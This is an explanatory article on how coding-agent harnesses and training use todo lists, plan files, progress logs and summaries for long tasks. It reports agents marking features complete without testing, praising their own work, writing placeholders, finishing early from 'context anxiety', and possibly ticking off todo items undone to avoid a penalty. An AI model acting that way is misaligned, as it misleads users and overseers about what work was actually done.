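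A harness can enforce the same restriction more firmly by withholding tools. In OpenDev's plan mode, the model receives only read-only tools, so it has no editing tool to call even if it ignores its instructions. By contrast, the rules for using the list in TodoWrite and update_plan are only instructions to the model.

*plan prompt*, a January 2026 revision of the instructions for Codex's plan mode, lists editing files, applying patches and running a formatter that rewrites files as actions that carry out the plan. In each turn, the model must either ask the user a question or deliver a finished plan with a title.

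The Claude Code team tried three ways for the model to ask users questions. They first let it attach questions to ExitPlanMode, the tool it uses to submit a plan for approval, but this confused the model because the user's answers could contradict the plan. They then asked it to write questions in a special text format, which it did unreliably. Finally, they built a separate tool that displays the questions and stops the agent until the user answers. They prompted the model to use this tool particularly in plan mode, so it could find out what the user wanted before submitting a plan.

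### Interactive planning in Devin

Cognition built the approval step into the start of Devin's sessions. Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025), published on 3 April, calls the feature Interactive Planning. Devin responds within seconds with relevant files, its findings and a preliminary plan for the user to edit.

Cognition's *Interactive Planning* describes how Devin plans in two stages. Devin first searches an index of the repository and returns relevant files and questions about the work. The index covers the main branch and can miss very recent changes. Devin then usually writes a more detailed plan, often with code snippets and links to the relevant code, so the user can check whether it has found the right places. By default, it waits thirty seconds for comments and then goes ahead even if the user hasn't read the plan, unless the user has told it to wait for approval.

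In May 2025, Cognition announced a different rule. Devin would rate its confidence as green, yellow or red, including after it made a plan, and would wait for approval only when it was unsure. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reports that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end with a pull request that the user merged. This suggests that the ratings have some predictive value, but it does not show that the plans helped, since easy tasks would tend to receive green ratings and succeed with or without a plan. The rule also depends on Devin recognising its own mistakes, because a wrong plan rated green goes ahead without review.

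Cognition involved users in planning because the person assigning a difficult task may not yet know exactly what should change, Scott Wu of Cognition explained in *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* (Wu, 2025). Someone who asks for better error handling, for example, has to decide what the program should do in each kind of failure. Wu described users exploring the code with Devin until the task was clear and then handing it over. As an illustration, he suggested that a person might closely follow 10–20% of a task and leave the rest to the agent. Such a plan helps users decide what they want, whether or not the model needs it as a memory aid.

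### When reminders made the list too rigid

As the models improved, the Claude Code team found that reminding Claude of its todo list made it act as though it had to stick to the list, instead of changing it when it realised it needed a different approach.

In the refactor, suppose the agent discovers at call 4 that the three functions differ on purpose, because each one reads dates from a different country. Merging them would be a mistake, so the agent should drop the remaining steps and tell the user. It could replace the entire list with one TodoWrite call. But the harness might keep inserting a reminder that "Switch the callers" is in progress. If Ji is right that repeating a plan at the end of the context gives it more influence, these reminders would make the agent more likely to continue with the mistaken plan.

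Ji also reports that when the context contains many similar actions, a model tends to continue the pattern even after it stops being useful. Manus did this when reviewing a batch of 20 résumés, so its builders introduced small variations in how the harness presented actions and results. Ji doesn't apply this to todo.md, but a list that reappears in the same form every few turns could have a similar effect.

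The Claude Code team based its account on using the product and gave no figures for how often Claude kept to a bad list, with or without reminders. The cause is also uncertain. The newer models may have become better at keeping track of their goals, so they lost little without the reminders and had more to gain from changing course. Or they may have become more obedient, treating reminders as orders where older models had treated them as hints. The second explanation requires no change in how the models plan. Codex's instructions at least allowed the model to revise its plan if it gave a reason.

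By the time Opus 4.5 arrived, the team also wanted several agents to work from one list. TodoWrite did not suit that, and the team replaced it with a set of tools called Tasks.

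## Plan files and progress logs for work longer than one context window

A list of steps and statuses is enough for a refactor that an agent can finish in one window. On longer work, the agent may have to resume with only what the harness kept, and it can't tell from "Accept blank dates: pending" where the blank dates come from or why the parser should accept them. From mid-2025, developers had agents keep fuller documents on disk, and the practice has continued even as windows have grown. In July, a programmer writing on slhck.info (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex could keep going far longer than he had expected a year before. He still wouldn't hand a whole project to one session, because a model can get worse at using information well before its window is full.

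### Plans that a stranger could follow

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (October 2025) describes a way to make Codex write a design document and work from it. The user adds a file, PLANS.md, which contains the rules for writing a plan. The repository's standing instructions for coding agents, kept in AGENTS.md, require Codex to write such a plan for any complex feature or significant refactor.

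OpenAI calls the resulting plan an ExecPlan. The name is arbitrary and OpenAI hasn't trained Codex on it, so Codex writes ExecPlans by following instructions in a repository file. Training may still have made Codex better at following instructions this long.

The main rule is that the plan must be self-contained: an agent should always be able to restart the work from the plan alone. The writer must assume a reader who is new to the repository, remembers nothing, and has only the current files and the plan. The plan therefore defines its terms, names files by their full paths, and gives the exact commands to run and the output to expect. The writer must also include any knowledge the work depends on rather than link to an outside web page.

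An ExecPlan also has four sections that the agent must keep up to date as it works. For the refactor that merges three date parsers into one, they might contain the following.

| Section | What the agent records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Timestamped checkboxes, with half-finished steps split into done and remaining | Switch the callers (done: 9; remaining: 5) |
| Surprises & Discoveries | Unexpected findings, with short evidence | The export script passes blank dates; its test fails with the new parser |
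| Decision Log | Each decision, with its reason, date and author | Accept blank dates, because one of the old parsers did |
| Outcomes & Retrospective | Results, gaps and lessons, at major milestones and at the end | One parser replaces three; no caller has lost a format it relied on |

A todo list covers only the first row, much of which a new session could reconstruct from the code. The code wouldn't show why blank dates are accepted. When the agent changes course, it has to log the reason, update every section to match and add a note at the bottom of the plan. But with TodoWrite, the agent can replace the whole list in one call without giving a reason.

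The agent should also write steps that it can safely run twice, because if a session stops halfway through a command, the agent may be unable to tell in the next session whether the command took effect. Each milestone needs a result that a person can observe, such as a web address that returns a particular response, because OpenAI wants to prevent code that compiles and satisfies the wording of a request but does nothing useful. The agent must also reread PLANS.md if the file is no longer in its context, which requires it to notice after compaction that the file is missing.

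OpenAI tells the agent to resolve ambiguities on its own and continue to the next milestone without asking the user. The user's best chance to correct a mistake is therefore before implementation starts. A wrong assumption not corrected by then goes into a document that the agent will treat as reliable in later sessions.

OpenAI says a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI doesn't describe the task or the quality of the result, or report running the same task without the file. An agent can also work that long because it is slow or keeps undoing its own changes, so the duration alone is weak evidence that the plan helped.

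### Twenty-five hours with four files

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (February 2026) describes a longer run in more detail. An OpenAI developer gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository and asked it to build a design tool. Codex ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool let several people edit a canvas together, comment on it and export their designs. The developer described it as testable but not production-ready.

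This version divides the plan among four files:

- Prompt.md contains the specification: goals, things to leave out, hard constraints and the checks that define "done".
- Plan.md divides the work into milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass, with commands to verify it. If a check fails, the agent must fix the problem before moving on.
- Implement.md tells the agent how to work, which includes following the plan and keeping its changes within scope.
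- Documentation.md records the current status, decisions and their reasons, and known problems.

An agent that keeps revising a single ExecPlan can also revise the goal in it, perhaps to match what it has already built. Here the specification is in a separate file that stays fixed while the status file changes. Plan.md also has notes on past decisions to stop the agent from switching back and forth between designs.

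The developer called this "durable project memory" the most important technique in the run, but also credited newer models with following instructions reliably for much longer. Codex also ran tests after every milestone. With one run and no comparison, we can't tell how much the files contributed. The increase from seven hours to 25 doesn't measure an improvement in the files either, because OpenAI had released newer models in the meantime and doesn't say what the earlier task was.

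Thirteen million tokens would fill a 200,000-token window 65 times, but Codex may have started afresh fewer times than that, since the total may count the same text each time the harness sends it to the model. OpenAI doesn't say how often Codex compacted the conversation or reread the files afterwards.

### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) reports that Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a production-quality web app from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The harness it describes uses one prompt for the first session and another for all later ones.

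In the first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer, the agent writes a setup script named init.sh, a log named claude-progress.txt and a list of the features the finished app should have. It then makes a first commit in git, the version-control system. The list for the claude.ai clone had over 200 features. Each entry is in JSON, a structured text format, and has a description, steps for testing the feature and a "passes" field that starts as false. One entry covers the "New Chat" button, which should create a fresh conversation, and has five test steps, from opening the main page to seeing the conversation in the sidebar.

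Public Notes' *TL;DR*, a summary of the post, gives the routine for later sessions, which amounts to this:

1. Read the progress log and the feature list.
2. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
3. Test it from end to end, as a user would.
4. Commit the code and update the files for the next session.

Working on one feature at a time addresses the first failure, in which the agent tried to build the whole app at once. It would run out of context partway through a feature, and the next session had to guess what had happened from half-finished, undocumented code and spend much of its time getting the app to work again. Anthropic asks the agent to end each session with code clean enough to merge, so that the next session can start on a new feature straight away. In that next session, the agent reads the log and git history to learn what was done earlier, and it uses the setup script instead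 of working out how to start the app.

The feature list mainly addresses the second failure, in which an agent starting a new session late in a project would see a working app and declare the job finished. If the list shows 60 features passing and 140 failing, the agent has a clear reason to continue. The initializer writes the list before any code exists, so there is no working app to make a shorter list look sufficient.

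A third failure, reported in a summary that shares the post's title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, was that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end. The test steps in each entry address this by listing what the agent should try before it changes "passes" to true.

The team chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to an account of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026). To record progress, the agent only has to change one field in one entry, while with TodoWrite it has to rewrite the whole list.

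At ten minutes each, 200 features would take about 33 hours. If each entry in the feature list is 90 tokens long, the whole list is 18,000 tokens, or 9% of a 200,000-token context window. Reading it in full in each of 200 sessions would use 3.6 million tokens. An agent can avoid most of that by searching the file for entries that still fail.

A greater weakness is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. In a later post, Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own work, and that apps from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had bugs when someone tried to use them. The test steps therefore can't have fully solved the third failure. Anthropic's next harness used a separate evaluator. Anthropic gives no figures for the November design and no comparison with versions that leave out individual parts, so its explanation of what each part does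 is a developer's judgement.

### The "Ralph Wiggum" loop

The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley had published a cruder method in July 2025. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduced it to one line of shell script:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The script sends PROMPT.md to a new Claude Code session, waits for it to end, then starts another with the same prompt. None of the conversation carries over, so a session can build on earlier work only through the files.

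He used the loop to build a compiler for a new programming language called Cursed. In each session, the agent follows a prompt to read the specifications and fix_plan.md, a prioritized list of outstanding work. It then chooses the most important item, checks that the code doesn't already contain it, builds it and runs the relevant tests. If they pass, the agent updates fix_plan.md and commits it with the code.

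Huntley insists on one item per session because he had only about 170,000 tokens to work with, and he found that results got worse as the agent used more of them. He admits that rereading the specifications every time is wasteful. When the agent learns something about building or running the project, it adds a short note to AGENT.md for later sessions.

He trusts the plan much less than OpenAI or Anthropic does. His planning prompt warns that fix_plan.md may be wrong, and he deleted the list several times while building Cursed. To replace it, he ran the loop with a different prompt that had up to 500 sub-agents compare the code with the specifications and list what was missing. The specifications and the code are the lasting record, so the agent can produce a new plan from them whenever it needs one. Replacing the list can avoid the rigidity that the Claude Code team saw when reminders kept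 an old list in front of the model, but it loses any reasons or warnings that were only in the old list.

The loop failed in several ways. Sometimes the agent searched the code, missed an existing feature and built it again. Huntley would occasionally wake up to a codebase that didn't compile, and had to choose between discarding the changes and writing new prompts to repair the code. Mistakes in the files were harder to notice. It took him a month to spot that a specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, and by then the loop had wasted a lot of time on it. The agent also tended to write placeholders instead of full implementations. Huntley attributes this to training that rewards code that compiles, but he gives no evidence about how Anthropic trained the model.

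Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, describes using the loop to clean up the front end of an existing product. He spent about an hour on a document of coding standards, half of it with an engineer, and then told the agent to make the code match. The agent spent six hours writing its own refactoring plan and working through it. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but other people had changed the same code in the meantime, and the team never merged it. Dex now runs the loop once a night and merges one small change at a time. In another experiment, he had one loop write specifications for a productivity app and a second loop build it. He didn't read the specifications until the app turned out badly, and then found they were far from what he wanted.

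Anthropic released an official plugin for the method in December 2025. It uses a stop hook, a piece of code that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. Dex objected that the plugin missed the point of the technique, which he sees as dividing work into small pieces with separate context windows. He considers the long running time only a side effect.

The plugin does guard against the agent claiming too early that it has finished. The agent has to state that the task is complete, and its instructions forbid it to say so falsely, even if it thinks the task is impossible. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* criticises this wording for trapping the agent in a request it may never satisfy. An agent in that position would have no honest way to end the loop itself, whereas an ExecPlan at least gives it a place to record what remains undone.

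Developers now use the term "loop engineering" for designing systems that prompt agents in place of a person, a practice The Pragmatic Engineer traces to Huntley's script. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a script and a JSON file. He thinks the products from Google and Anthropic mostly make the same pattern recoverable, secure and easier to monitor.

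### Plan files in open-source projects

Huntley may not be unusual in treating plans as disposable. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 repositories of established software projects on GitHub in May 2026. They found 85 plan files in 10 of them. One Salesforce repository contained 66 of the files, 64 of them from a single developer.

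The 85 plans averaged 876 words. Of these, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 on the files to change and 40 on testing. In length and structure they were closer to an ExecPlan than to a todo list, but only seven changed after the commit that added them. Plans from commits that named Claude or Cursor as a co-author were no more likely to change (2 of 27) than the rest (5 of 58).

Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most of the files were short-lived records of a task. The figures support that for plans in a project's shared history, but they are little evidence of how often an agent goes back to its plan while working. If an agent reads its plan forty times in an afternoon, ticks off twelve steps, and then commits the plan with the finished code, Git records one commit and no revisions. Git doesn't record reads, and developers often combine several commits into one before merging,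 which erases the revisions between them.

The study also doesn't show how many projects use plans. The researchers looked only for Markdown files in the plan folders of three tools (Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini), and only on each repository's main branch. They would have missed an ExecPlan in a general documentation folder, Anthropic's claude-progress.txt and Huntley's fix_plan.md. They would also have missed a file like IMPLEMENTATION_PLAN.md, which Apache's *spec-loop* (a Ralph-style loop) stores beside its script and uses as its list of work. Most plans probably never reach a shared repository, because they stay on the developer's machine or disappear with the session.

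The low rate of revision may also mostly reflect one developer's habits, because 66 of the 85 files came from one repository. The researchers suggest comparing changes made with and without a plan in that repository, to see whether the planned ones merge faster or are reverted less often. Developers may reserve plans for harder tasks, so the comparison would have to account for the size of each change and who made it.

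### What a handoff note must include

Only 21 of the 85 files had a section on design constraints and decisions, though others may have included constraints under different headings. Constraints deserve attention because they are often the hardest information for an agent to find on its own in a new session.

Suppose an agent is changing how a shop's database stores prices, from decimal numbers in a column named price to whole pence in a new column named price_pence. During the first session, the user mentions that the warehouse has a nightly report that still reads the old column. The code for the report is in another repository. The agent completes half of the work and leaves this note:

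> Done: added price_pence, copied all prices, switched the checkout. Tests pass. Next: switch the product pages, then delete any columns that nothing uses.

The note describes the finished work accurately. The second session switches the product pages, searches the repository for the old column and finds nothing that reads it. It deletes the column, and the tests still pass. That night the warehouse report fails. The second session followed its instructions and checked its work, but neither the note nor the repository showed that the report used the column.

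An adequate note would be 33 words longer:

> I added price_pence, copied all prices and switched the checkout. Tests pass. The next step is to switch the product pages. Do not delete the old price column without asking the user, because the warehouse report reads it every night. The report's code is in another repository, so a search here won't find it and our tests don't cover it.

An agent that saw only "do not delete the old column" in a later session might search the repository, find no use of the column and decide that the instruction was out of date. The extra sentences explain why that search would be misleading. Because they give the reason for the restriction, they also let the agent recognise when it no longer applies, for example after the warehouse has changed its report.

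Leaving out "switched the checkout" would have done much less harm, because the agent could have learned that from the code. A note most needs the facts that the next session could not find without it, especially those where a wrong guess would do the most damage. The same applies when a model writes the summary during compaction. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* repeats Huntley's point that summarising can lose constraints.

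The formats differ in how well they would preserve this warning. An ExecPlan has an obvious place for it in the Decision Log, which also requires a reason. Anthropic's feature list contains things to build and test in the app, and a report in another repository isn't one of them, so the warning would have to go in the progress log. In Huntley's loop, a warning in fix_plan.md would be lost the next time he deleted the list. The agent couldn't recover it from the code, so it would need to be in the specifications.

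A test that fails when the old column is missing would give some protection with any of these formats, since they all include an instruction to run tests. But a later session might mistake the test for a leftover and delete it. Huntley has the agent write down why each test exists, because later sessions won't have the original reasoning in their context. He found that this helps the model decide whether to keep, change or remove a test.

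## Training that rewards models for keeping notes

Developers had to tell their agents to write the plan files and logs described so far. In September 2025, while adapting Devin to Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition found that the model wrote notes without being told to. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model treated the file system as its memory and often created files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, both for the user and for its own later use. It did this more as it neared the end of its context window, and it wrote more summary text when the window was shorter. In some sessions it used more tokens writing summaries than working on the problem.

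Cognition inferred that Anthropic had trained the model to store its working state outside the context. This is an outsider's guess from the model's behaviour, made after little testing; *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) mentions only "the past few days". Public repositories are full of changelogs, so the model could have learned to keep notes by imitating human programmers. Imitation wouldn't explain why it wrote more near the end of its context window, which human programmers don't have. But a model that can tell its window is filling up might work out that it should save its progress, without ever being rewarded for it.

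Cognition also tried removing some of its own memory management and relying on the model's notes. It reported that performance fell, but gave no figures. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the model couldn't identify what was missing. Cognition thought better prompts would probably help, but that reinforcement learning had not yet made the notes reliable. If its account is right, a model can start writing notes often before it learns to write good ones, so writing more notes doesn't show that they have become more useful.

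### Context anxiety

Sonnet 4.5 also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and gave very precise figures. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to stop it wrapping up early, so Cognition added another at the end.

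Cognition had more success when it turned on the one-million-token window, which Anthropic was then offering as a test feature, but capped each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. The usable space hadn't changed, so the hurry must have depended on the model's estimate of its available space, not on the amount of text it was reading. The cap also kept the price down, because Anthropic charged double the input rate for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to its *Understanding the context window*.

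This was the same tendency that led an Anthropic engineer to rely on context resets until Opus 4.5.

### What developers say they trained

Anthropic calls the underlying ability "context awareness". Its Claude 4.5 models can track their remaining token budget, and Anthropic says they can save the state of a complex task and continue it in a new context window. This is weaker evidence that training rewarded note-keeping than a description of the rewards would be, because it only describes what the models can do.

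Anthropic also released a memory tool, which lets a model keep files outside the conversation. On an internal set of search tasks, Anthropic found that combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old material from the context window, improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain came from clearing the window. Because the comparison holds the model fixed, it doesn't show whether training made the model better at using the memory tool.

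OpenAI has been more explicit about training. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the claim. OpenAI says it has seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours. It doesn't explain how it rewarded the summaries produced during compaction. All the evaluations it published with the model had compaction turned on, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the compaction training.

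Cursor makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes self-summarization, a form of compaction in which Composer thinks about what to keep before it summarizes its context. The shortened context also includes the state of its plan, the remaining tasks and a count of earlier summaries.

Composer goes through the same cycle in training, so one training run can contain several stretches of work joined by summaries. Cursor gives the final reward to every token the model produced in the chain, including the summaries. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor reused the Composer 2 recipe for Composer 2.5.

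### How a reward for the outcome can teach note-taking

Nobody has to grade the summaries for this to work. Suppose a harness cuts a long run into K segments. In segment k, the model starts from the task and the previous note, does some work, and ends by writing the next note. Let y_{k,t} be the t-th token that the model writes in segment k, and c_{k,t} the text in its window just before it writes that token. In its simplest form, policy-gradient training moves the model's weights θ in the direction

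A · Σ_k Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_{k,t} | c_{k,t})

The term for each token is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely in that context. A is the advantage, which is positive when the run did better than other attempts at the same task and negative when it did worse. The sum includes the tokens of both commands and notes, all multiplied by the same A. Tool outputs appear only in c, so the model isn't trained to produce them.

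A note is output at the end of one segment and input to the next. The training calculation doesn't measure which words of the note the next segment used. A note's usefulness affects training only by making the run more likely to succeed, which raises the advantage, A. Averaged over many runs, training makes a note more likely if runs containing it do better than average, and less likely if they do worse.

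Many developers calculate the advantage A with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs the model several times on the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four runs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

In the refactor that merges three date parsers, compaction might come just after the agent discovers that the export script passes blank dates.

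| Run | Note at the cut | What happens next | Reward | Advantage for every token, including the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The export script passes blank dates, so the parser must accept them." | The agent handles blank dates | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "Good progress so far. Carry on with the callers." | A failing test reveals the blank dates again | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | "Good progress so far. Carry on with the callers." | The agent never handles blank dates | 0 | −1 |
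| 4 | "The export script passes blank dates, so the parser must accept them." | The agent handles blank dates but breaks something else | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the useless note in run 2 as much as the useful one in run 1, and it discourages the useful note in run 4. Each note is reinforced once and discouraged once, so the model doesn't learn from this group which is better.

The difference appears only over many groups. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after the useful note and 40% of the time after the useless one, and writes each half the time. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The useful note has an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.41, and the useless one about −0.41. But if a failing test always reveals the blank dates, the agent succeeds equally often after either note, and both average advantages are zero. Outcome rewards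 therefore teach a model to record what it couldn't easily find in the next session, which is also the information a handoff note most needs.

*FoldAct* points out that a summary changes everything the model sees afterwards, while an ordinary command leaves the earlier context in place. This complicates training because the inputs from which the model learns its later actions change as its summaries do. FoldAct calculates separate losses for summaries and actions, so that each gets its own training signal.

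The same reasoning suggests how context anxiety could arise. Suppose an agent that stops now has a 50% chance of passing the tests, while one that continues has a 70% chance if the work fits in the window and fails if it doesn't. If the chance of running out of space is q, continuing succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − q), which is less than 0.5 once q exceeds about 29%. A model rewarded for passing the tests would learn to finish early when space is short, and if it underestimated the remaining space it would finish too early. This is a conjecture about Sonnet 4.5, since Cognition's observations don't show how Anthropic treated runs that overflowed. Some developers do train on such runs, including Cursor, which chose not to exclude them.

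### Composer's shorter summaries

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's self-summaries with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on a set of hard programming tasks. The compaction prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and it produced contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The self-summary prompt was little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and the summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. The self-summaries halved the error that compaction caused, whether the harness triggered compaction at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

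This is fairly good evidence that training can improve notes. It can't show that training makes a model write notes more readily, because the harness decides when Composer has to summarise. If Cursor ran both methods on the same trained model, part of the advantage may also come from familiarity, since that model had practised continuing from its own short summaries and not from long, structured ones.

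Cassano and Rush also published a summary that an early version of Composer wrote while getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The job took 170 turns, and the summary reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. It includes a warning not to strip the finished program of its symbol table, because the simulator uses the table to find where the program starts. It also includes a note that the expected image had never appeared in tests, and suggestions for what to investigate next. A later session would need both the warning and the reason for it. Because Cursor selected this one example, it doesn't show how often Composer wrote summaries this good.

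Cursor's training affects todo lists more directly, by penalising Composer for creating todo items and leaving them unfinished. Composer can avoid the penalty by doing the work, by marking items as completed without doing them, or by not making a list. The penalty could therefore lead Composer to make fewer lists.

Cursor also noticed during training that the model had begun to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and gave this as an example of behaviour that can call for an additional reward. Cursor doesn't say whether the comments contained plans, but they show that training can move a model's reasoning into a place no one designed for it. These comments survive compaction because they are on disk.

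### Training a model to open and close subtasks

The harness controlled when Composer wrote a note. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the model controls this itself. The researchers gave Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, a "branch" tool that starts a subtask and a "return" tool that ends it with a short message. When the model returns, the harness removes the branch's steps from the context and leaves only the message. The researchers intended the model to plan in the main thread and to search, edit and test in branches. The context window was 32,768 tokens, and the model could use up to ten branches.

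The researchers found that rewarding only the outcome was not enough. The model did bulky work in the main thread, or finished a subtask and started the next one in the same branch. They added three penalties. The first applied to main-thread tokens once that thread had filled half the context window, except in turns that opened a branch. The other two applied to work outside a branch's subtask and to failed tool calls. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agent changed as follows:

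| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches per run | 3.05 | 3.80 | 5.90 |
| Branches that kept to their subtask | 47.3% | 41.9% | 75.4% |
| Runs finished within the context limit | 78.1% | 61.2% | 96.2% |
| Issues resolved | 49.2% | 56.4% | 58.0% |

With only the outcome reward, the model opened about a quarter more branches but managed them worse, and fewer runs finished within the limit. It still resolved 7.2 percentage points more issues, so it must have improved mostly in other ways. Branching rose more when the researchers also penalised the alternative to branching. This larger increase shows that developers can train the habit, but not that it appears by itself when only success is rewarded. The penalties added 1.6 percentage points to the score, or eight of the 500 issues.

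The model learned to open more branches for larger tasks. Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, into a single request. The model opened 32.6 branches on average for requests with 50 questions, although its training tasks had needed at most ten.

### Teaching notes by imitation

Developers can also teach a model to keep notes by having it imitate examples. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of coding agents that had never summarised their work. They inserted calls to a summary tool at suitable points, such as the end of a subtask, and had a language model write each summary. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 20,000 such examples.

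The original commands stayed the same when summaries were inserted. The agent had chosen the commands after each summary without seeing it, so the run's success is not evidence that the summary was adequate. These examples can teach a model what a summary looks like and when to write one, but they give a much weaker signal about what information the next steps need.

A comparison in the paper separates the benefit of having the tool from the benefit of training to use it. Each agent had up to 500 steps on SWE-Bench Verified:

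| Method | Issues resolved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 48.8% | 2.54 million |
| The harness summarises at a set length | 53.8% | 5.18 million |
| Summary tool, with ordinary training on coding tasks | 55.0% | 5.07 million |
| Summary tool, with training to use it | 57.8% | 2.75 million |

Giving the model the tool raised the score by 6.2 points, and training it to use the tool added another 2.8, or 14 issues. The training also cut token use by nearly half. Both models had 20,000 training examples, so the 2.8-point gain didn't come from more data. At a 150-step limit, the trained model led by only 1.8 points. The training mattered more on longer runs, when the model had to rely on its summaries more often.

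### SWE-MeM: imitation, then reinforcement learning

*SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its tool lets an agent choose any span of earlier steps and replace it with a summary. With each call, the agent must also state the remaining work, which the harness adds at the end of the context. The model thus rewrites its plan whenever it clears space, and the new plan goes in the position that Ji thought made Manus's todo.md effective.

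To create training examples, the researchers ran the model they intended to train and had GPT-5.1 write the summaries and plans during the run. The model had to continue from that text, and the researchers kept only the runs that passed the tests. This checks the notes more strictly than inserting them into a finished run would. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a context window of 32,768 tokens throughout.

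| Setting, on SWE-Bench Verified | Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No memory tool, 32K window | 5.2% | 38.6% |
| No memory tool, long window | 7.0% (128K) | 51.6% (256K) |
| GPT-5.1 writes the notes, no training | not reported | 58.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 41.6% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 43.4% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning mainly let the larger model write its own notes instead of relying on GPT-5.1, and its score rose only from 58.4% to 58.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by 1.4 points, or seven more issues solved, and helped the smaller model solve nine more. These gains are small and could reflect better coding as well as better notes.

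GPT-5.1, which wrote the notes, also had instructions to check the current fix for mistakes, such as a misunderstood bug or an edge case the agent had not tested. Some of the improvement from 51.6% to 58.4% could therefore have come from a stronger model reviewing the work, as well as from the preserved information.

The clearest increase in voluntary note-taking came from training the models to imitate selected examples of early memory-tool use. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the smaller model made only 2.3% of its calls to the tool before its context window was short of space. A second round, on the selected examples, raised this share to 16.1%, and from 4.1% to 14.7% for the larger model. Both models still made most of their calls when space was already short.

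During reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tried to avoid rewarding notes like the one in run 2 above by multiplying each step's training signal by either 1 or 0. In a successful run, a summary got 0 if it removed more than 80% or less than 20% of the text it replaced, if it covered too few steps, or if it didn't match the steps it claimed to cover. Summaries written too late also got 0. These rules would probably give "Good progress so far" a 0 because it is so short. A longer note that faithfully describes unimportant work could still pass.

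*Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) addresses the usefulness of notes more directly. It trains a separate model to update a file named Memory.md after each task in ways that help with the next one. The coding agent only has to read the notes, so better notes wouldn't mean that the agent had learned to write them.

Gao and colleagues also took the memory tool away from the trained models and gave them a 256,000-token window instead. The smaller model's score fell from 43.4% to 37.6%. Training may have made it depend on written notes, or it may have done worse because it had trained only with short contexts and long, uncut histories were unfamiliar. It kept most of its improvement over the original 7.0%, so most of what it had learned must have been about solving coding tasks.

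### When a note is worth its tokens

In all these experiments, the developers supplied the format and usually a reason to use it. When notes are optional, outcome rewards should encourage a note if the amount it adds to the chance of success, Δ, is greater than the amount its tokens subtract from the reward, λ. A tight context window should raise Δ, because without notes the agent would lose information or run out of room.

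Sun and colleagues also trained agents without branches, using the same base model and data, which allows a rough test. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agent without branches resolved 48.0% of issues with a 32K window and 57.4% with a 327K window, while the agent with branches resolved 58.0% with a 32K window. Branches therefore gave an advantage of 10 percentage points over the agent with the same short window, but only 0.6 points, or three issues, over the agent with the long window. If writing the messages lowered the reward by 0.02, the net benefit would be +0.08 in the first comparison and −0.014 in the second.

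The advantage over a long window was larger on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent with branches answered 62.0% of questions correctly and the long-window agent 54.0%. Researching such questions may fill the window with more irrelevant text than fixing a bug does. SWE-MeM's result with the tool removed also suggests that notes can help even when everything would fit in the window. Sun and colleagues' comparison tests this more fairly, because they trained the long-window agent with the long window. Even with long windows available, Anthropic recommends compaction as the main approach to long agentic work.

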